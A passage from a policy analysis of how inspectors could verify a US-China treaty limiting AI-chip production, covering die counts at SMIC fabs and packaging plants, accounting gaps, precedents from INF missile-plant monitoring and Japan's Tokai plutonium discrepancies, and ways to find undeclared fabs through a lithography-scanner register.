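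The boundary should therefore enclose every building that a wafer can reach without passing a checkpoint, regardless of who owns the building or what the company is called. The bridge would then be inside the boundary, and inspectors would watch the outer doors of both buildings. If SMIC objected to including the second building, it could remove the track and let inspectors seal the opening.

Patel and colleagues infer that the buildings share tools or wafers but don't document particular transfers. An automated track needs a record of where it has sent each box, so inspectors could check for transfers by comparing that record with the machine logs in both buildings.

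The article also describes neighbouring plants with no bridge between them. Pengjin High-Tech, which wasn't on the American list, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a maker of advanced logic chips that was on it, and a company called Pensun had a new fab next to one of SMIC's. Patel and colleagues link Pengjin and PXW to Huawei. Somebody could carry a box of wafers between such plants in a few minutes, so the safest course is to monitor the exits of both. At a minimum, each plant should declare all the partly finished wafers it receives. Finding undeclared plants would require a different kind of search.

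### Where to put the main count

Counting dies at the fab records every die before anyone can divert it. If SMIC sent 5 per cent of its good Ascend dies to an undeclared packaging line, Huawei could gain about 75,000 extra chips a year at the output Epoch AI expects. Inspectors at the declared packaging plants would not notice, because those dies would never arrive there. China's strength in packaging makes such a line a realistic worry. Inspectors at the fab would also know about new dies roughly two months before they became finished chips, if 3DTested's figure for packaging and assembly time is right.

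The disadvantage is that inspectors might also learn which machines a fab has and the order in which it uses them. These are among a fab's most valuable secrets, and at SMIC they could also show how the company got around export controls. Harack and colleagues call the general problem a trade-off between transparency and security, because a state may believe that the openness needed to prove compliance makes it less safe.

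China has less to hide at packaging plants than at fabs, since export controls don't cover most packaging tools. Packaging plants also produce the finished chips that a treaty would limit, so inspectors wouldn't have to estimate how many dies survive assembly. A count there would include dies that never passed through a monitored fab. SMIC may have made up to 1.9 million surplus dies in 2025, and if China left them out of its opening declaration, inspectors' next chance to find them would be at a packaging plant.

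A halt regime would need counts at both the fab and the packaging plant, because neither is enough alone. The main count should probably be at the fab's exit and test area, outside the rooms where SMIC processes wafers. Inspectors there would see wafer numbers, coarse images and test results, but no machine settings. If another company does the testing, the wafers should travel there under seal and inspectors should count the dies there. A second team at the packaging plant would record the dies and memory that arrive and the chips that leave. The number of good dies leaving the test area should match the number reaching the packaging plants within a few days, after allowing for dies still in transit.

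This arrangement would keep inspectors out of the most sensitive rooms on most days. They would still have to walk through the fab at least once to confirm that it had no hidden exits, and again after any major construction.

### What inspectors did at Votkinsk and Magna

The United States and the Soviet Union tried something similar at missile plants. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned a class of ground-launched missiles and allowed each side to station inspectors permanently outside one plant in the other country. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the first 24 American inspectors reached Votkinsk, a closed city near the Ural Mountains, on 2 July 1988. On the same day, 21 Soviet inspectors arrived at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah.

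Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at the plant, day and night, for up to 13 years. They could patrol the perimeter and check what came out, but they couldn't go inside.

Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still making the SS-25, which it allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked alike, and their canisters were similar in size and weight. The clearest differences were the SS-25's third stage, which the SS-20 lacked, and its longer second stage (3.07 metres, compared with 2.87). The inspectors therefore had to look inside the canisters.

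The treaty's inspection protocol, also hosted by FAS, allowed the site one main portal and no more than two other exits, which sensors would monitor. Inspectors could weigh and measure any vehicle leaving the site, including railway wagons. Vehicles too small or too light to hold a banned missile could leave. For any other vehicle, the plant had to declare whether there was a missile inside, and inspectors could scan the canister. Eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened and measure the missile. Since the Soviet side couldn't predict which canisters inspectors would choose, even a few openings made it risky to hide an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister.

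Soviet inspectors at Magna checked any cargo longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02 metres, according to FAS's account of the first year. The 1991 START treaty also used portals. The U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol* lists television cameras among the equipment inspectors could install.

American inspectors were at the plant's gate a month after the treaty came into force, but a year later their large X-ray scanner, CargoScan, still wasn't ready, according to FAS. Soviet officials had to approve its technical documents, Soviet engineers had to finish its buildings, and both sides had to agree on how to use it. In March 1990, the two governments were still arguing over whether CargoScan was ready when a missile left the plant, an episode that Lifflander (2015) calls the "Votkinsk missile crisis". Scher and Thiergart's estimate of less than a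 year for fab monitoring therefore seems reasonable for inspectors, ordinary cameras and audits, but optimistic for wafer scanners that SMIC would have to let foreigners install beside its production lines.

Chips are also harder to check for than missiles. At Votkinsk, inspectors could ignore a car or a small van because no banned missile would fit inside. One person can carry a box of 25 wafers, which could hold the dies for 640 to 960 Ascend 950s. Eleven 950PRs would exceed the draft treaty's memory limit, and a single wafer could supply more than twice that many. Chip inspectors would therefore have to check bags, parcels and rubbish as well as lorries.

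Inspectors would learn little from a package's weight and outside measurements. An X-ray could show how many dies the package contains and roughly how large they are, but not whether they work or how fast they run. To find that out, inspectors would have to run a sample of the chips on test equipment they trusted.

Inspectors would also have different tasks under the two treaties. At Votkinsk, the permitted number of SS-20s was zero, so finding one would have proved a violation. Under a halt regime that let China keep making AI chips, inspectors would expect about 4,100 legal Ascends to leave the packaging plants every day and would look for any that didn't reach their destination.

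## Judging whether the accounts balance

Inspectors who follow individual shipments could catch a chip that vanished between two counts. To learn whether a whole country's chips are where its government reports them to be, they would also have to add up the accounts at regular intervals, perhaps once a year:

*Unaccounted-for chips = opening stock + production − verified destruction − chips installed at declared sites − declared closing stock*

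The installed chips include those already in place when the year began. The closing stock is everything finished but not installed, such as chips in warehouses and lorries. If the country traded chips, inspectors would add its imports and subtract its exports. The first two figures in the example below come from the earlier estimates of Huawei's finished chips at the end of 2026 and its output that year. The other entries are invented.

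| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 2,800,000 |
| Production during the year | + 1,500,000 |
| Verified destruction | − 100,000 |
| Installed at declared sites | − 3,900,000 |
| Declared closing stock | − 290,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 10,000 |

The missing chips are about 0.2 per cent of the 4.3 million that inspectors started with. At Huawei's average chip performance for 2026, they equal roughly 5,900 H100s, which could exceed the draft treaty's limit for prohibited training in two days. The chips might be in a secret data centre, a warehouse might have miscounted, or a clerk might have entered one shipment twice. The equation would show the same shortfall in each case.

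### When a gap means something

Nuclear inspectors do the same calculation, and the IAEA calls the result "material unaccounted for." If a plant handles separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the result should be zero, and anything else points to a problem that inspectors should investigate. If a plant handles powders or liquids, the IAEA expects a nonzero result because nobody can measure such material exactly.

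Finished chips can be counted one by one, and each has a serial number, so honest accounts should balance exactly, and inspectors could list any chips they can't find. If inspectors have to calculate production from the number of wafers and an assumed yield, the total is an estimate, as it would be for a powder, and even honest accounts might not balance exactly.

Suppose inspectors know both the opening stock and the year's production with a typical error (one standard deviation) of 1 per cent. That is 28,000 chips for the stock and 15,000 for production. If the errors are independent, they combine like this:

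*Error in the gap = √(28,000² + 15,000²) ≈ 32,000 chips*

The gap of 10,000 would then prove nothing, because errors alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about three-quarters of the time.

Inspectors therefore need to decide in advance how large a gap should raise an alarm. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, describes the rule that the IAEA once used. An alarm set at 1.645 standard deviations goes off by mistake 5 per cent of the time. For a real loss to have a 95 per cent chance of triggering it, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger:

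*Smallest detectable loss = 3.29 × relative error × amount handled between counts*

In 1990 the physicist Marvin Miller applied this rule to Rokkasho, a large Japanese plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. With an error of 1 per cent and one full count a year, the smallest detectable loss was 246 kilograms. The IAEA's goal was to detect 8 kilograms, its "significant quantity" for a weapon. According to Lyman, the IAEA later dropped the rule, and he suspects it did so partly to hide how poorly the methods performed.

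Applied to Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026, the rule gives these results:

| Error in the production count | Smallest detectable loss in a year | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 247,000 chips | 145,000 |
| 1% | 49,000 chips | 29,000 |
| 0.1% | 4,900 chips | 2,900 |
| 0.01% | 490 chips | 290 |

Counting chips every month would help somewhat. With an error of 1 per cent, inspectors could detect a sudden loss of about 4,100 chips within a month, but a patient cheat would take a few hundred a month instead. Inspectors should therefore also add up the monthly gaps, since honest mistakes partly cancel out and theft always pushes the total the same way. If the monthly errors are independent, the smallest detectable loss over a year falls from 49,000 chips to about 14,000. If the same mistake recurs every month, such as a wrong yield estimate, the smallest detectable loss stays at 49,000.

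Frequent counts also produce more false alarms. An honest country with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm each month would have a 46 per cent chance of at least one a year. Lyman would accept more false alarms in return for greater sensitivity, and compares them to the delays people put up with at airport security. Between the United States and China, tolerating more false alarms could work only if an alarm led to a routine recount before anyone made an accusation.

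### How small a gap matters

The answer depends on what the missing chips could do. The table uses the draft treaty's fairly optimistic assumptions about training speed.

| Missing H100-equivalents | Time to pass the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Operations in 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days | 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 10<sup>26</sup> |

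Scher and colleagues set their limit slightly below the computing used to train leading models in mid-2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A thousand missing H100-equivalents could do about three times as many operations as DeepSeek-V3 took in four months. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, so any tolerance for missing chips is a judgement.

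If negotiators chose 1,000 H100-equivalents as their significant quantity, inspectors would have to detect the loss of about 1,700 average Ascend chips, or 0.11 per cent of Huawei's output for 2026. The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium, 8 kilograms, was a similar share of Rokkasho's yearly plutonium. To detect a loss that small in a year, inspectors would have to keep their error below 0.04 per cent. They could do that by reading serial numbers, but not by estimating yields.

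Some supporters of an agreement think much less precision would be enough. They favour a simpler deal in which each country destroys a fraction of its chips, because destruction is easier to confirm than how a chip is used. They expect intelligence agencies to be able to estimate the other side's stock to within 5 per cent fairly easily. They also think governments probably won't start hiding chips until late, so ordinary business records will exist, and that each government could help by proving how many chips it has.

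Sceptics reply that SemiAnalysis's and Bloomberg's estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by about 50 per cent. IFP's range for China as a whole is even wider, and its highest figure is four times its lowest. The sceptics also doubt that intelligence agencies will do better than independent researchers in the next few years. Official records might not settle the matter either, since Beijing and Washington could each reasonably distrust figures from the other's chipmakers.

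Even an error of 5 per cent can matter a great deal if the cuts are deep. Suppose a country has a million chips, hides 50,000 and destroys 90 per cent of the rest. It keeps 95,000 declared chips and 50,000 hidden ones. The deal was meant to leave it 100,000, so it has nearly half as many again. In general:

*Excess over the agreed level = hidden share × share destroyed ÷ share kept*

The same hidden chips would put the country only 5 per cent over the agreed amount after a 50 per cent cut, but would leave it with almost six times that amount after a 99 per cent cut.

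The sceptics have the better case on Chinese chips. Estimates accurate to within 5 per cent may be realistic for Nvidia, whose sales, suppliers and exports leave extensive records. No published estimate for Huawei is nearly that accurate, and the useful records are inside Chinese companies. Intelligence agencies could obtain some of them by spying, but it would be better to request them under a treaty.

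A percentage tolerance would also treat the two countries very differently. On Epoch AI's estimates for 2026, 5 per cent of Huawei's output is 44,000 H100-equivalents, while 5 per cent of Nvidia's is 1.15 million, more than Huawei's entire output. Inspectors would have to count Nvidia's output to within 0.2 per cent to keep the error to 44,000. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to insist on a tolerance in H100-equivalents, which would make the American count more demanding than the Chinese one.

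Supporters of the draft treaty don't expect inspectors to find every chip. One guess among them is that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring worldwide, mostly because owners hid them beforehand or assembled clusters from gaming chips. That range is based on the assumption that inspectors would track effectively all new production.

The top of that range looks more plausible than the bottom at first. Epoch AI counts public allegations of diverted or missing chips totaling almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and thinks the true amount smuggled into China is almost certainly higher. But smugglers hid these chips from American officials, not necessarily from Beijing. If the Chinese government offered an amnesty, owners might declare many of the chips in the opening stock.

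### How a plant could hide dies in its yield

A declared plant could cheat most easily by reporting good dies as bad. Suppose SMIC processes 40,000 wafers of Ascend 950 dies a year, with 143 dies on each wafer, and reports that 40 per cent of the dies work when half of them do.

| | True figures | Declared figures |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| All dies | 5,720,000 | 5,720,000 |
| Good dies | 2,860,000 | 2,288,000 |
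| Rejected dies | 2,860,000 | 3,432,000 |

The wafer count and the total number of dies both balance. Yet SMIC has 572,000 good dies that inspectors think are scrap, enough for 286,000 chips if none failed in packaging, or 229,000 at Epoch AI's packaging yield of 80 per cent. The 286,000 chips would equal about 145,000 H100s, or 168,000 at the average rate for all of Huawei's 2026 chips. Huawei would still need memory and an undeclared packaging line, but the 950PR's memory is probably plentiful.

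A declared yield of 40 per cent for the 950 wouldn't look suspicious, since outside estimates for SMIC range widely. Inspectors could compare it with the yields of other products from the same process, such as phone chips. By the yield model used earlier, about 79 per cent of phone dies should work if the 950's true yield is 50 per cent, but only 73 per cent if it is 40. To pass off a true yield of 50 per cent as 40, SMIC would therefore have to falsify both figures consistently.

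Counting the rejected dies is a more direct test. If SMIC has removed the hidden dies, its scrap store will hold only 2,860,000 dies instead of the expected 3,432,000. Inspectors might be able to weigh the scrap instead of counting it. A die of that size weighs about 0.7 grams at a wafer's normal thickness, so the scrap would be roughly 400 kilograms short of its expected 2.5 tonnes. SMIC could make up the weight with blank silicon or old rejects, so inspectors should also photograph a sample and, if the dies carry identification numbers, compare those with the test records.

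If no one has yet removed the good dies from the scrap store, the count will be correct, so inspectors will have to retest some of the supposed rejects. One in six would work. The next table shows how many randomly chosen dies they would need to test for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that works.

| Declared yield (true yield 50%) | Good dies hidden | H100-equivalents | Rejects to retest |
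|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 572,000 | 145,000 | 17 |
| 49% | 57,200 | 14,500 | 152 |
| 49.9% | 5,720 | 1,450 | 1,500 |

Retesting therefore takes little effort, even to catch small lies. It needs to happen along with the count, because counting alone misses good dies that are still in the store, while retesting alone misses dies that have already left.

The harder problem is deciding what counts as a good die. Huawei may reject a die because it runs too slowly to sell, even though it would work well enough in a secret cluster. Retests of rejected dies would therefore find some that work, even if Huawei were hiding nothing. Huawei also writes the test program, and might design the die to fail until someone entered a code. Inspectors could run their own simple calculations on the dies, but they would need Huawei's help to operate an unfamiliar chip.

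A better solution is to make the yield irrelevant. The draft treaty's rule for broken chips, which count as working until their certified destruction, would do this if it also covered loose dies. Inspectors would then have an account that contains no judgement about quality:

*Dies printed = dies packaged + dies destroyed + dies in stock*

Every term is now a count of items, so the gap should be zero. SMIC couldn't hide chips by understating its yield, because any die it called bad would still have to reach the crusher. At the declared yield, inspectors would have to account for about 9,400 rejected dies a day, which together weigh less than 7 kilograms. SMIC would want to keep some rejects for its engineers to study, and inspectors could leave those under seal. The same rule would apply to dies inside failed packages at packaging plants.

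### The missing plutonium at Tokai

Waste has caused problems in nuclear accounting too. The IAEA expects an error of about 1 per cent when a plutonium reprocessing plant balances its accounts, but 4 per cent for stored scrap and 25 per cent for stored waste. Such errors affected the accounts at Japan's Tokai plant, which extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel.

In January 2003, Japan disclosed that the plant had measured 206 kilograms less plutonium since 1977 than power stations calculated they had sent it. This was nearly 3 per cent of the total and, as Lyman notes, about 25 times the IAEA's significant quantity. The power stations' figure came from a computer model of their reactors, so the discrepancy was between an estimate and a measurement, much like a gap between SMIC's expected output and a count of its chips.

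Investigators from the government, the IAEA and the plant's operator found most of it. MEXT's *核燃料サイクル開発機構東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), a report by Japan's science ministry, gives this breakdown:

| Explanation | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Entered liquid waste without passing through the measuring tank | 106 kg |
| Decayed before the plant measured it | 29 kg |
| Stuck to the metal tubes that had held the fuel | 12 kg |
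| Still unexplained | 59 kg |

The largest part had bypassed the measuring tank when workers washed out filters. The operator and an American laboratory developed a detector that counted neutrons to find the plutonium on the tubes.

The remaining 59 kilograms was about 0.9 per cent of the plutonium the plant had processed, which MEXT considered reasonable given the errors in the measurements and calculations. The IAEA endorsed the revised figures, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). Lyman questioned how MEXT could be so precise about plutonium in waste and on tubes, both of which are hard to measure.

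Even the revised gap was more than seven significant quantities, so the accounts alone could not rule out a diversion. The IAEA also relied on seals, cameras, inspections and checks for undeclared activity. Japan's cooperation probably added a good deal to the agency's confidence, and inspectors could not assume the same cooperation from SMIC.

The investigation was slow. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reported that the IAEA agreed with Japan in 1996 to take random samples of the liquid waste, and told the authorities in 1998 that its results differed from the operator's. Japan corrected the accounts five years later, and MEXT expressed regret for the delay. Hidden chips, by contrast, could be used to exceed the draft's training limit within days.

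Lyman describes a second dispute at Tokai, in a plant that made plutonium fuel. By 1994, about 69 kilograms of plutonium was unaccounted for, and the operator believed it was stuck inside the sealed boxes where workers handled the powder. Its instruments were too imprecise to prove this. The IAEA wanted the boxes cut open, and the operator refused until an American campaign group made the shortfall public. The operator then shut the plant, spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, and reported in November 1996 that less than 10 kilograms was still unaccounted for.

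Both disputes ended because the material was still there to examine. Chip inspectors should therefore not let a plant crush its rejected dies until the accounts for those wafers balance.

### What to do when a gap remains

Inspectors would first look for ordinary mistakes by recounting warehouse stock, comparing both parties' records for each shipment and checking for duplicate serial numbers. If the gap remained, they would need more access than usual, including to machine logs, a larger sample of rejected dies and rooms they normally don't enter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes employee interviews in fab inspections. These would be particularly useful for detecting falsely reported yields, because some of the engineers who run the tests would have to know about the deception.

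The treaty should set these steps and their deadlines in advance. At the Tokai fuel plant, the operator could refuse the decisive step as long as nobody outside knew about the dispute. A rule that the other parties must be told about any gap still unresolved after, say, 30 days would remove that option.

The draft's remedy at the plants is to halt production wherever the technical body can't track the output (Article VI). The article doesn't mention gaps in the accounts, but a large gap that nobody can explain is good evidence that tracking has failed. An annex could set the size of gap that triggers a halt.

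Under Article III, however, the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions. Read literally, the article would let China veto a finding that SMIC's monitoring was inadequate. Once production had stopped, the United States could veto the decision to let it resume. An automatic trigger would prevent the first problem, and a fixed list of conditions for restarting would reduce the second.

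A halt would also have to cover both new wafers and chips already in production, since Huawei's suppliers could have the equivalent of a million Ascends in progress. Inspectors would need to seal those wafers and dies, or the packaging plants could keep shipping chips for months. The halt would give China a reason to explain the gap, but it wouldn't recover any missing chips.

Article VI also lets the Executive Council cap each year's production of AI chips. The cap should leave room to replace old chips and expand approved uses modestly, while preventing a stockpile that a country could use after leaving the treaty. Both countries would have to agree to the cap, since the council acts by consensus, and Beijing could object that the cap would freeze China's position behind the United States.

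A cap on production would reduce the number of missing chips that an error in the accounts could hide. If Huawei made 500,000 chips a year instead of 1.5 million, the smallest loss that a count with a 1 per cent error could detect would fall from about 49,000 chips to about 16,000. On the American side, the same 1 per cent error on Nvidia's 2026 output would hide losses of up to about 760,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much as Huawei's entire output for the year.

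## Looking for undeclared fabs

China could make Ascend chips at an undeclared plant that would not appear in the declared plants' accounts, even if those accounts balanced exactly. A halt regime would therefore also need a way to find undeclared fabs.

### Why a secret fab would be hard to build

Fabs are among the hardest factories to hide. SEMI, the industry's trade association, describes a large fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month and puts each through 1,500 steps over about four months. Such a plant needs a lot of electricity, ultrapure water and special gases, and thousands of staff.

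A fab also needs machines that very few companies make. McGuire says five American, Dutch and Japanese firms hold 80 to 85 per cent of the world market for chipmaking tools, and a larger share for the most advanced ones. Chinese toolmakers had only 14 per cent of their home market in 2023. McGuire thinks a fab using Chinese tools alone could probably make only 90-nanometre chips, which first went on sale in 2004. Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, adds that the machines are room-sized and easily damaged, so the maker usually helps to install them. He knew of no case of a Chinese firm diverting one.

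Scher and colleagues add that the narrow supply chain behind Nvidia's chips would be hard to copy in secret. Probably only two or three of TSMC's plants run the process that most AI chips use, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only company that makes extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines.

They expect monitoring to be feasible despite China's separate supply chain, and that may well be true of SMIC's known fabs. But being able to monitor known fabs doesn't show that anyone would find an unknown one.

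### Why watching for EUV machines would fail

ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China, because the Dutch government has blocked the sales since 2019. SMIC makes its 7-nanometre-class chips with immersion scanners, an older type of machine that projects deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light through a thin layer of water. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes those chips to DUV machines that Chinese firms bought from ASML and stockpiled before export restrictions took effect. Inspectors who looked only for EUV machines would miss every fab that now makes Ascend chips.

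The older machines are also much more common. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* estimates that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. According to Patel and colleagues, even ASML's NXT:1980 series, which China could still import in 2025, can make 7-nanometre-class logic. The small number of toolmakers therefore limits how many more machines China can buy, but not how it uses the ones it already has.

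### What outsiders know about Huawei's fabs

Outsiders were able to learn a lot about Huawei's network of affiliated chip companies without access. In 2024, Patel and colleagues estimated that the network would spend $7.3 billion that year on foreign chipmaking equipment, up from almost nothing in 2022 and enough to make it the world's fourth-largest buyer. More than half of the equipment came from American companies, since many of the affiliates weren't on the American list of restricted firms.

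Patel and colleagues pieced the network together from company ownership, equipment spending and satellite images. Toolmakers' customer lists are another source. A congressional investigation cited by McGuire found that several restricted Chinese chipmakers, including the memory company SwaySure, were among the top 30 customers of every major toolmaker from 2022 to 2024.

The network also includes a toolmaker, SiCarrier, which TrendForce describes as a spin-off from a Huawei laboratory. Patel and colleagues say that SiCarrier has raised $2.8 billion and that Huawei created it to copy foreign machines. They also say Huawei has bought more than $9 billion of tools, partly to use and partly to reverse-engineer. The German think tank MERICS reported that SiCarrier showed 13 types of equipment at a trade fair in March 2025, but none was a lithography machine.

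In 2025, the Financial Times identified three new plants in Guanlan, a suburb of Shenzhen. According to heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*, the newspaper used satellite images showing construction since 2022, site visits, and sources close to the manufacturers. The newspaper believed that Huawei ran one plant itself and that SiCarrier and SwaySure ran the others.

Other outsiders disagreed about which company owned which fab. Sources told the trade publication DIGITIMES that the supposed Huawei plant was probably SwaySure's. The Korean outlet The Elec concluded from satellite images that SwaySure had three fabs, one of which reportedly used only SiCarrier's tools. If so, that fab would barely appear in foreign sales records. But SiCarrier had no lithography machine on sale, so the fab either had another company's lithography machines or wasn't making advanced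 chips.

The reported network has kept growing. *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* (Li, 2026) describes a state-backed memory plant that Huawei and SwaySure are reportedly building in Shenzhen. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) repeats a claim that Huawei effectively controls at least 11 fabs through state-owned fronts. The claim relies on press reports and analysts' posts, and Huawei denies it.

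Outsiders have therefore been fairly good at finding large buildings and much worse at establishing who runs them and what they make. These plants were also easier to find than a fab that violated a treaty would be, because their owners hid the link to Huawei but not the buildings, and bought tools from foreign companies that keep records of their sales. Nobody can work out from the fabs outsiders found how many they missed.

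### A register of lithography machines

Inspectors could look for missing machines as well as hidden buildings. Every 7-nanometre fab in China needs immersion scanners, and ASML had 98.7 per cent of the world market for them in 2024. Nikon, its only rival, sold 11 in its 2024 financial year. A register could list every scanner either company has delivered to China. China would declare where each one is, and inspectors would visit and check its serial number.

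The register's value depends on how many scanners a secret fab would need:

*Scanners = wafers a month × exposures per wafer ÷ exposures one scanner can make a month*

AnandTech's *TSMC* gives a top speed of 275 wafers an hour, or 6,600 a day, for the best DUV scanners of 2020. ASML's current flagship reaches 330 an hour, according to Tom's Hardware. Scanners in working fabs process fewer because they stop for maintenance and adjustment. At a cautious 4,000 wafers a day, a scanner makes 120,000 exposures a month.

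SMIC's process needs many exposures per wafer. A post on the industry forum SemiWiki, based on images of an opened chip, puts the two lowest wiring layers at four exposures each. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* cites a comparison in which a 7-nanometre process without EUV needs roughly 19 multiple-patterning masks from the transistors up to the second metal layer. Higher layers add to that total, though simpler machines can print many of them. The table uses 19 exposures as a minimum and 40 as a generous allowance for the whole wafer. The last column uses the illustrative yields from earlier and ignores packaging losses.

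| Wafers a month | Scanners at 19 exposures | Scanners at 40 exposures | Ascend 950s a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 390,000 to 580,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 to 1.7 million |
| 5,000 | 1 | 2 | 1.9 to 2.9 million |
| 60,000 | 10 | 20 | 23 to 35 million |

A single scanner could therefore print enough dies for about as many chips as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. A real fab would probably have two or three, so that one breakdown didn't stop production. It would also need dozens of other machines and a supply of memory.

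The register would have to be almost perfect. If inspectors could account for only 95 per cent of the 180 machines, the missing nine could print 27,000 wafers a month. Near-perfect accuracy is realistic because a scanner is huge and costs nearly $90 million, and the seller knows who bought it. But Patel and colleagues point out that a buyer can have tools delivered to a warehouse and later install them in any fab.

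Some scanners will be missing for innocent reasons. AI Futures Project notes that Chinese firms can take imported DUV machines apart to learn how they work, and a dismantled scanner would look much like a hidden one in the records. The draft treaty's rule for broken chips would work here too, so that a scanner would count as working until inspectors had seen its remains.

### Servicing and spare parts

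Service records would help inspectors find machines that have moved. McGuire thinks China probably couldn't keep its DUV scanners running without ASML's help. He says foreign engineers still work on site at advanced Chinese fabs, including SMIC's and Huawei's. ASML should therefore know where most of its machines are, and which owners have stopped asking for parts. Servicing and upgrades brought in €2.8 billion of ASML's €9.3 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so the records must be extensive.

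A secret fab would have to manage without these visits. It might do so for a long time, since Khan says imported tools could take years to fall into disrepair. Its engineers could also take parts from other scanners. The register should therefore cover the most important components, such as lasers and lenses, as well as complete machines.

The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, could make the register harder to maintain. The bill, which had cleared a House committee by July 2026, would ban the sale and servicing of immersion scanners throughout China. The ban might well slow SMIC down, but it would also remove the foreign engineers best placed to notice a missing scanner, and it would give Chinese firms another reason to make their own parts. If Washington wanted a halt agreement, it might do better to allow servicing in return for the service records.

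Other equipment and materials could provide a partial check. Each scanner works with a track, a machine that coats the wafer with light-sensitive resist and then develops the pattern after exposure. Tokyo Electron had 89 per cent of the track market in 2022, so inspectors could register tracks too. Chinese companies supply less than 1 per cent of the resist for immersion scanners, so foreign sellers know roughly how much China uses. But one secret scanner among 180 would use only about half a per cent of that amount, too little to distinguish from ordinary waste.

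### How Chinese-made scanners would weaken the register

The register is most reliable while foreign companies sell nearly all the machines, but that has begun to change. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported in July that the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna was leading production. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) says the company has delivered its first five immersion machines for testing in fabs. China plans to build about 20 more in 2027, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

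The machines reportedly print 28-nanometre features in one exposure and could reach 7 nanometres with several. Nobody has published their speed or accuracy. The machines may depend on imported parts, since Chinese firms are well behind in lasers and precision lenses.

Forecasts of when such machines will be good enough for commercial use differ widely. The bank UBS, cited by TrendForce, expects high-volume production of Chinese immersion scanners within two to five years. AI Futures Project expects machines capable of 7-nanometre production to enter large-scale commercial use in the mid-2030s. A Chinese prototype from 2025 looked roughly comparable to ASML's 2007 machines, and the industry took another 8 to 11 years to get from those to 7 nanometres. At the same pace, China would get there between 2033 and 2036. A second method, based on how long the whole industry took, gives 2032 to 2038.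 The forecasts differ partly because they cover different milestones, since a factory can build many scanners before any of them can make 7-nanometre chips profitably.

A secret fab wouldn't need to be profitable, so it could use Chinese scanners years before an ordinary fab would want them. One scanner working at a third of the speed assumed above could still print 1,000 wafers a month at 40 exposures each. Even at a tenth of the illustrative yields, those wafers would be enough for 39,000 to 58,000 Ascend 950s a year, or about 20,000 to 30,000 H100-equivalents.

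EUV is a more distant problem. StratNews Global's *China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ Targets Semiconductors* summarises a Reuters investigation into a prototype EUV machine that former ASML engineers helped to build in a Shenzhen laboratory. The machine, finished in early 2025, could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip by the time of the report. TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* reports that the government is aiming for working chips in 2028, though people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. UBS doubts that China will develop EUV tools within a decade, and AI Futures Project expects large-scale commercial use in the late 2030s.

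If the EUV prototype succeeds, a secret fab would need fewer exposures, since one EUV exposure typically replaces three or four DUV exposures. Its success would also show that a register of complete machines isn't enough, because the builders used parts from older ASML machines and intermediary companies concealed who was buying them.

With no foreign seller to consult, inspectors would have to count Chinese scanners where they are made, much as they would count chips at a fab. This would be easiest to start now, while there are only a few machines. If they started after Aishengna had made a hundred, they would also have to add the existing scanners to the register, just as they would have to account for chips made before inspections began.

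### What satellites, power data, purchases and insiders can detect

A country can also search from outside, without permission, using national technical means such as satellites and signals intelligence. Wasil and colleagues review several of these methods and ways to evade them, but focus mostly on finding secret data centres. The table shows how the main methods apply to fabs.

| Method | What it could detect | What it could mistake for a secret AI-chip fab |
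|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | A large new building with cooling equipment and power lines | Any other fab, or a factory that makes tools |
| Power data | A heavy load, day and night | A data centre or an ordinary fab |
| Purchase records | Tools, parts and materials from abroad | A stockpile, or tools for reverse-engineering |
| Insiders | What the plant makes, and for whom | A rumour or a deliberate falsehood |

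Satellites are best at detecting construction. The Guanlan plants took about three years to build, so a country that checked regularly would have many chances to notice a similar project. But a 7-nanometre fab looks much like a 28-nanometre one from above, as the arguments over who owns the Guanlan plants suggest. A small production line inside an existing factory might look no different from outside.

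Power data have the same weakness and are harder to get. Wasil and colleagues suggest obtaining grid data through espionage or placing sensors on the grid. The main difficulty is that a small fab might use no more power than many ordinary factories. If a fab that makes 100,000 wafers a month draws 100 megawatts, one that makes 3,000 might draw only a few megawatts, though probably more than the proportional 3 because a cleanroom needs constant air conditioning. Sharing a site with a power station or a declared chip plant could also hide the fab's power use.

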